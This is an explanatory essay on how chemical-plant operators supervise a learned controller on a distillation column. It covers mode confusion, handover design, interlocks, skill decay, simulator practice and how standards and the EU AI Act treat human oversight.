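Mode confusion occurs when operators believe one form of control is active but a different one is. Suppose an operator thinks the column's PID loop is running and lowers its level setpoint from 50% to 48%. Nothing happens, because the learned controller is controlling the column and does not use that setpoint. The operator tries 45%, still sees no effect and turns to something else. An hour later, when nobody remembers the entry, an automatic fallback switches the PID loop on and it starts driving the level down to 45%.

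Bainbridge cites Enstrom and Rouse, who stress that people must know which tasks the computer is doing and how. Otherwise they have the same problems as a human team in which nobody is sure who is responsible for what.

Switching between modes also makes work harder for a while. Rowan (2023), in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, ran three experiments, each with 40 people doing several simulated tasks at once. Their workload stayed raised after a task passed between manual and automatic control. The controller at the Darmstadt factory resumed by itself whenever the temperature returned to its permitted range. In a plant with operators on duty, it would probably be better to leave a learned controller off after an automatic fallback until someone has found the cause and switched it back on.

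### Who should start the handover?

The US Army has tested whether pilots do better when they control the handover themselves. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: pressing buttons when lights came on, tuning a radio on request, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing the fuel in two tanks. Automation could take over any task, but performed only about as well as a novice or slightly better.

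The simulator estimated the pilot's workload from the tasks in progress. In half of the sessions, the system proposed automating a task when the estimate became too high and giving one back when it became too low, and the pilot could accept or ignore each proposal. In the other half, the system made these switches itself and the pilot could not reverse them. Half of the sessions of each kind also had a panel that displayed the workload estimate and the thresholds for switching.

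Pilots who controlled the switches had clearly better situation awareness, which the researchers measured partly by freezing the screen and asking questions. These pilots also spent less time watching the tasks they had handed over. The researchers interpret this as a sign of trust, although the pilots' answers to trust questionnaires did not differ significantly. Workload was about the same with both kinds of handover. The panel raised workload and lowered situation awareness.

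One of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Pilots who had switched the automation themselves could be expected to remember this, so part of the benefit is unsurprising. The benefit is still relevant to plants, because an operator with mode confusion doesn't know what is automated.

The rest of the study applies less well to plants. The system gave a task back when the pilot had too little to do, whereas a plant controller that reaches its limits returns control just as the operator is about to have too much to do. The pilots worked in ten-minute sessions on tasks that needed attention every few seconds, and they did not have to find out why a process was drifting. The panel result is not a reason to avoid showing operators the heat delivered or a valve's remaining travel, because the panel only showed when the automation would switch, with no added information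 about the tasks themselves.

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handovers as the default and forced ones only for emergencies. A plant can combine the two if it has enough time. With 30 minutes left, the controller could ask the operator to take over. If nobody responds within ten minutes, it could automatically hand the valves to the PID loops and sound an alarm.

### Shutting down without waiting for the operator

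If operators need 24 minutes to take over and may have only five, a company can decide not to depend on takeover. An interlock that stops the heating at a fixed temperature acts within seconds, and nobody has to work out what the policy was doing first.

The interlock has to be independent of whatever it backs up. Suppose operators fail to stop a dangerous rise in one case in ten, and the interlock fails in one case in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both protections fail in one case in 1,000. But if the operators and the interlock rely on the same temperature sensor, and it reads wrongly in one case in 50, both fail in at least one case in 50, or 20 times as often. The same problem arises if the interlock shares a sensor with the learned controller.

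Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap. Elsewhere, her answer depends on how fast a failure develops.

| Situation | Bainbridge's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | The operator can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand |
| Less time, but enough for a practised reaction | Rehearsed manual responses; automate any actions that do not fit into the time |
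| Failure within seconds, without warning | Reliable automatic response at whatever cost; if that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, do not build the process |

Some processes cannot be stopped safely. An aircraft has to keep flying, and some chemicals stay dangerous when the plant is off. *Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) describes a chemical plant hit by Hurricane Harvey in 2017, where the staff could not keep a flammable material cold enough. It decomposed and caught fire, endangering people up to a mile and a half away. Shutting down the plant would not have helped, because the material needed continuous cooling.

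After a shutdown, operators also have to restart the plant. After the same hurricane, the US Chemical Safety Board warned plants that restarting is hazardous because many activities happen at once and people run many automatic systems by hand. *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) quotes this warning as a reason to study how well people remember start-up procedures. An interlock that trips too easily therefore makes operators do more of the work they are least prepared for, and may tempt them to bypass the interlock.

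Engineers can also build interlocks only for conditions they have thought of. An interlock on the column's level does not protect against a leak in a pipe that nobody monitors. Automatic shutdown is the better protection against fast, well-understood dangers, but operators must still handle slow, unfamiliar faults and processes that have to keep running. These cases demand the most understanding.

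### How fast the skill fades

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines results from 457 research reports on skills that people had stopped practising. They lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months without practice, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Someone out of practice may therefore still work quickly but make many more mistakes. If accuracy fades steadily, operators would need to practise about every three months to avoid losing more than a quarter of the accuracy they gained in training. This is only a rough guide for control rooms, because the analysis covered skills that involve physical movement, and plant operators depend more on judgement.

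How quickly people forget a skill also depends on the kind of task. In their review of 58 studies, Klostermann and colleagues found that people most quickly forget fixed sequences with a definite beginning and end, such as the start-up of a power plant, and retain continuous tasks better. More able people learn more in training but seem to forget at the same rate as others.

Annette Kluge, a psychologist at Ruhr University Bochum, and several colleagues have studied how to slow this loss. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 engineering students to start up a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve once a tank held 200 litres, and the students had to complete it within three or four minutes. One group learned this fixed sequence, another learned a version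 that branched depending on a temperature, and a third had to carry out two sequences at once.

In the second week, three quarters of the students had a refresher of about 30 minutes. Some practised the start-up four times with the manual. Others did it once as a test, after reading that a town's water supply depended on them. The rest of this group did exercises about the procedure, such as putting its steps in order, without running the plant. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help. The table shows the average amount of purified gas, in litres.

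| Task | No refresher, week 1 | No refresher, week 3 | Practice, week 3 | Test, week 3 | Exercises, week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | 337 | 83 | 207 | 135 | 113 |
| Sequence with a branch | 396 | 19 | 106 | 160 | 1 |
| Two sequences at once | 490 | 44 | 294 | 159 | 157 |

The fall from week 1 to week 3 looks worse than it was, because the week 1 figure is each student's best of four attempts and the week 3 figure is a single first attempt. The comparison between groups in week 3 is fairer. Students with a refresher produced significantly more than those without in two of the three tasks, but the result for the branching sequence was less certain. Practice led to significantly higher output than a test only when students had to run two sequences at once. Practice also included four start-ups and the test only one, so repetition alone may explain the advantage.

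In the 2019 experiment, 76 students learned the fixed sequence, and half of them practised it again after a week. On their first attempt in week 3, the two groups that had practised again produced 276 and 257 litres, compared with 150 and 127 for the two that had not. By the third attempt the difference had disappeared. The early difference matters less for a routine task than for a takeover, where the first attempt counts.

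One group in each pair had also done a stressful mock job interview and mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. The stress did not reduce their output, but they more often neglected the side task of reporting one tank's level every 50 seconds. An operator who takes over while managers watch might complete the procedure but neglect the rest of the plant.

The refresher made no difference to scores on a knowledge test about the procedure. A company that checks its operators' readiness with a written test could therefore miss a large loss of skill. However, the students took the test after five start-ups, which may have reminded them of what they had forgotten.

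These students had two hours of training, so the experiments probably exaggerate how fast operators, who have years of experience, would forget. They are better evidence that people need to carry out a procedure again, not just read about it.

### Practising on a simulator

How realistic a simulator has to be depends on what it is for. According to Bainbridge, a very simple one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators can learn fast, accurate reactions only on a realistic one. Pictures of a control panel are enough for faults that operators can recognise once the readings have settled, but operators need a simulator with changing readings for faults that show up in how the readings change.

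*What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of refresher training in the chemical industry. In the first study, 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. In the second, 45 people played a teamwork training game during their normal work and afterwards showed more of the behaviour it taught. Teamwork matters in a takeover because the control-room operator often needs a colleague outside to check equipment or turn a valve by hand.

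Exercises for a learned controller should start under the conditions of a real takeover. The simulator should run the current version of the policy and let it compensate for a fault for some time before the operator steps in. The operator then takes over with the valves nearly fully open and has to work out why. A session that starts with a steady plant and normal valve positions is easier than a real takeover. Some sessions should contain no fault, so that operators do not learn to switch the controller off whenever it does something strange.

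A simulator leaves out whatever its makers did not know about the plant. If a policy was trained in a simulator where the waste heat is always hot, operators who practise on that simulator learn the same false assumption. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies for unfamiliar events, using faults that the trainer knows about and the trainee does not. The review by Klostermann and colleagues supports this. Repeated drill helped people remember a procedure but not deal with new situations, while training in how the parts of a system affect each other helped with both. For example, an operator who has learned to compare a tank's inflow with its outflow can find a leak that was not in any exercise.

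### Practising on the plant

Bainbridge also suggests letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if a company finds this "laughable". Manual practice would reduce the saving from a controller like the one at Yokkaichi, which cut the steam used for level control by 40% compared with manual operation. If operators ran the column by hand for one hour in every eight, the saving would fall to 35%. If 20 operators each did so for one hour a month, it would be about 39%.

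One hour of manual running allows about four valve adjustments, which is little practice for someone who has never done the job. Operators can learn more from the hour if the learned controller keeps computing its own moves in the background. The operator chooses a valve position, compares it with the controller's choice and sees how the column responds. In this way, operators practise both controlling the plant and predicting the controller. But the company will choose a calm hour, so operators still have to practise upsets on a simulator. Bainbridge does not report a test of scheduled manual running, so its benefit for operators of learned controllers is a reasonable guess.

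Operators also learn about a plant by working in it. Many spent years outside as field operators before they moved to the control room, so they know where the equipment stands, how it sounds when it runs normally and which valves stick. For example, a control-room screen usually shows a column's condenser at the top, although the real one often stands on the ground. Someone who has stood beside it knows where to send a colleague. This experience is uneven because it depends on which faults occurred during those years, but it gives operators knowledge that does not come from the screen or the simulator.

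### When the present operators retire

Suppose a plant has 20 operators who all ran a column by hand before a learned controller took over. If the plant replaces one of them each year, then after ten years half of its staff will have run the column by hand only in exercises. The plant may look no different in normal running, and the change would go unnoticed if operators rarely took over.

Even experienced operators can forget important things. At the plant that caught fire after Hurricane Harvey, severe floods had occurred before, but none of the experienced operators remembered how bad they had been. A chemical plant operator quoted by Klostermann and colleagues wanted supervisors to plan shifts "so that everyone does everything regularly so that the knowledge doesn't get lost". On a plant with a learned controller, supervisors would have to include manual control in those shift plans.

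Veterans can pass on part of what they know while they are still at work by running simulator sessions and going through old upsets with newcomers, explaining what they noticed and why they moved a valve. The review also reports that people who taught a complex task retained more of it. If only veterans teach, that benefit is lost when they leave, so newcomers should start running sessions while a veteran is still there to correct them.

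## What do standards and laws require of human supervision?

Simulator sessions and manual running cost money, so a company may skip them if nothing requires them. Laws bind every plant they cover, but companies can usually choose whether to follow a regulator's guidance on what it considers good practice. Voluntary standards, written by committees of engineers, bind a plant only if a law, a contract or the company's own rules adopt them. Most rules for control rooms are voluntary standards, and most were written before chemical plants first used learned controllers.

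### Screens, alarms and control rooms

ISA-101, a 2015 standard from the International Society of Automation, covers operators' displays. A company that follows it writes down its design principles, analyses operators' tasks, arranges its screens from overview to detail and trains operators to use them. ISO 11064, an international standard in seven parts, covers the whole control room, from desk layout to evaluating the finished design. One of its design steps is deciding which functions to give to people and which to machines. A learned controller changes that division, so installing one is a good reason to repeat the step.

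ISA-18.2, revised in 2016, and its international counterpart IEC 62682, revised in 2022, cover alarms. Engineers who follow them justify each alarm, record the response they expect and track how many alarms each operator receives. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood. Just before the explosion at Milford Haven, which Britain's HSE still cites to show why alarm design matters, alarms came at 25 times that rate.

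HSE also advises companies to set alarms so that operators have time to respond before the situation gets worse. A controller can take away that time even if nobody changes an alarm. In the leaking tank described earlier, the low-level alarm sounded only after the controller had fully opened the inlet valve, so the operator had no way to refill the tank. An extra alarm at a valve opening of 80% would sound after 2.8 hours, more than three hours before the valve reached its limit.

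### Keeping protection separate from control

IEC 61511 (second edition, 2016) covers interlocks and other automatic protections in the process industries. It requires these protections to be separate enough from normal control that a failure in one does not disable the other. Engineers also may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. If the interlock behind it fails one time in 100, an accident would be expected about once in 1,100 years. The same limit applies to a learned controller however well it has performed, so four years without a problem at Yokkaichi would not justify assuming a lower failure rate.

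The standard requires companies to train operators until they understand what triggers each interlock, which hazard it prevents and when they may bypass it. The standard has no similar requirement for the controller that runs the plant the rest of the time.

### Laws on hazardous chemicals

The closest thing to a legal requirement for evidence of understanding is the process safety management rule, which the US workplace safety agency OSHA issued in 1992, before any of these standards. It covers plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, including flammable gases such as butadiene. Before a company changes its technology, it must assess the effect on safety and train the operators concerned. It must also give refresher training at least every three years and record how it checked that each employee understood the training.

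A company can meet this duty without finding out whether its operators understand a learned controller. The required training covers the process and the operating procedures, and the company chooses how to check that operators understood it. If the procedure says only how to switch the controller off, a short written quiz on that step could be enough. Kluge and her colleagues found that a written test can miss a large loss of skill. Three years is also a long interval for skills that can fade within months.

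In the EU, the Seveso III Directive likewise requires companies with large quantities of dangerous substances to train their staff and to plan changes to the plant.

### Guidance on AI in plants

The most specific official advice on operators' skills comes from cybersecurity agencies. The US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary.

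The agencies warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They advise companies to maintain those skills and to train staff to check the AI against other evidence, including their own senses. For example, a field operator at the column could confirm that the waste-heat pipe had gone cool. They want companies to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people, and to include AI failures in their emergency procedures. Logs should identify the AI separately from other machines and users, which would help an operator find out what moved a valve.

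CISA and its partners are more cautious about direct control than the companies in the deployments described earlier. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Google's operators found that approving every move takes a lot of effort, but the guidance offers a compromise in which people step in only at set thresholds. For example, the column's controller could act freely while the level stayed between 47% and 53%, and need an operator's approval for larger moves outside that band. Operators would then make some decisions, though mostly during disturbances, when they have the least time.

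The agencies recommend exploring explanation tools but say it is an open question whether they are adequate for plants. They also point out that international AI standards mostly concern office computing.

### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have so far published principles for AI but no detailed rules for using it in control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan ranks uses of AI by how much the machine decides, from giving insights to acting with no human intervention. A controller like Yokkaichi's would be at the second-highest level, where the machine decides and a person supervises. In 2024, the Canadian, British and American regulators jointly advised developers to consider how much autonomy an AI system has and how serious its failure would be.

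The older nuclear rules are more useful as a model for testing operators' understanding. US regulations have long required reactor operators to hold a licence. To keep it, they must pass an operating test every year and regular written examinations. Chemical plant operators generally need no such licence. Companies outside the nuclear industry can also use NUREG-0700, the US nuclear regulator's detailed guide to control-room interfaces, which HSE considers applicable to every sector.

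### The EU's human-oversight duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight, but only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists five things that the people assigned to oversight must be able to do. The second and third columns of the table below apply this list to the butadiene column and are not part of the law.

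| What overseers must be able to do | At the column | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Notice that the heat-recovery valve is opening and no heat is arriving | Stage the fault in a simulator |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Doubt a controller that has worked well for years | Include sessions in which it is wrong |
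| Interpret its output correctly | Explain why the steam valve moved | Ask about frozen scenes |
| Decide not to use it, or override it | Switch it off without asking permission | Read the procedures; ask operators |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Change to the fallback controller without a jump | Try it |

The last ability is harder to provide on a process plant than the law's example of a "stop" button suggests, because the column keeps boiling after the controller stops. Safety then depends on the fallback controller or on an operator who can still run the column by hand.

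The law originally had all its rules applying by August 2027. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended it, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure
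- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

Suppliers that follow the EU's official technical standards are presumed to comply with the AI Act. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, and it covers quality management, so suppliers still have no official standard for effective oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the original Act, a significant change in a system's design ends the grace period, so companies that retrain their controllers will need to know whether a retrained control policy counts as a significant change.

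### When is an industrial controller high-risk?

A controller can count as high-risk if it is part of critical infrastructure or a regulated product. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the list of critical infrastructure, which covers critical digital systems, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical plants are not on the list, though a plant that supplies gas or district heating might be covered.

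Even in critical infrastructure, only safety components count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes an AI system that optimises an electricity grid by forecasting demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes one that warns grid operators of outages, partly because that system does not act by itself. A learned controller does act by itself, so only the first reason could exclude it. The boundary is hard to predict, since the page classes one system for detecting anomalies in grid data as high-risk but not a very similar one.

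According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* page, AI used in regulated products, such as pressure equipment, is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and if the product must be assessed by an outside body. The July amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act where the technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly, as the French workplace-safety body Eurogip explains. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

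### The column as a test case

Suppose an EU plant installs the learned controller on its butadiene column, which an outside body must assess as pressure equipment. The plant uses the controller to save steam and keep the level steady. The July amendment clarifies that performance optimisation and automation are not safety functions by themselves.

The company also has to consider what happens if the controller fails. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or a fire, even though saving energy is not a safety function. A failure of the column's controller could likewise let the heating surfaces run dry.

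However, the guidelines also require the danger to be more than theoretical, and a separate interlock closes both heating valves when the level is very low. If the company can show that its interlocks also cover the other dangerous failures, it has a good argument that the controller is not high-risk. This is uncertain because the Commission published the draft guidelines before the July amendment and has not finalized them. The answer would change if engineers trained the policy to predict a runaway pressure rise and shut off the heating, because that is close to one of the Commission's examples of a safety function.

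A company with better interlocks may therefore have fewer duties to its operators under the AI Act. That makes sense for the dangers the interlocks cover, but not for the slow, unfamiliar faults that operators still have to handle.

| Rule | Does it bind the plant? | Does it require evidence that operators understand the controller? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, human oversight | Probably not with separate interlocks; otherwise from 2 August 2028 | No test of operators; the design must make understanding possible |
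| AI Act, AI literacy | Yes, already | No |
| US process safety rule | Only a plant in the United States | Proof that operators understood their training, which may barely cover the controller |
| IEC 61511 | Only if a law, contract or company rule adopts it | No, only understanding of the interlocks |
| ISA-101, ISA-18.2, IEC 62682, ISO 11064 | As above | No |
| CISA's joint guidance | No | No, though it recommends training |

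The AI literacy duty applies to every company that uses AI at work, whatever the risk. It originally required companies to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Since July 2026, under an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, companies have only had to take measures to support their staff's learning. A general course on AI might satisfy this requirement even if it didn't cover the column.

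### Can anyone meet an oversight duty?

Some critics doubt that a law can secure effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address a requirement for effective oversight. An inspector can check a stop button much more easily than an operator's awareness of their own over-reliance. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, one expert complains that people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying once a human is looking over the AI. Bainbridge went further and thought that monitoring a computer's decisions could be impossible.

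*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, argues that people must remain the final arbiters even where AI is more capable, because only they understand the wider context. The column example partly supports this. An operator may hear by phone that the unit supplying the waste heat is shutting down, which the policy cannot detect until the stream cools. But the call helps only if the operator also knows that the policy assumes a hot stream. The argument is a good reason to give operators the authority to intervene, but it does not show that they will know when to use it.

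Companies that run plants can test this more easily than many other users of AI because they can stage faults in a simulator. If operators caught 29 independent staged faults in a row, a company could be 95% confident that they catch at least nine in ten faults of that kind. With 15 operators, that takes about two faults each. Showing that they catch at least 99 in 100 would take about 300 faults without a miss. As with the frozen scenes, the result would be weaker evidence of how well operators catch faults on a quiet night shift after months without trouble.
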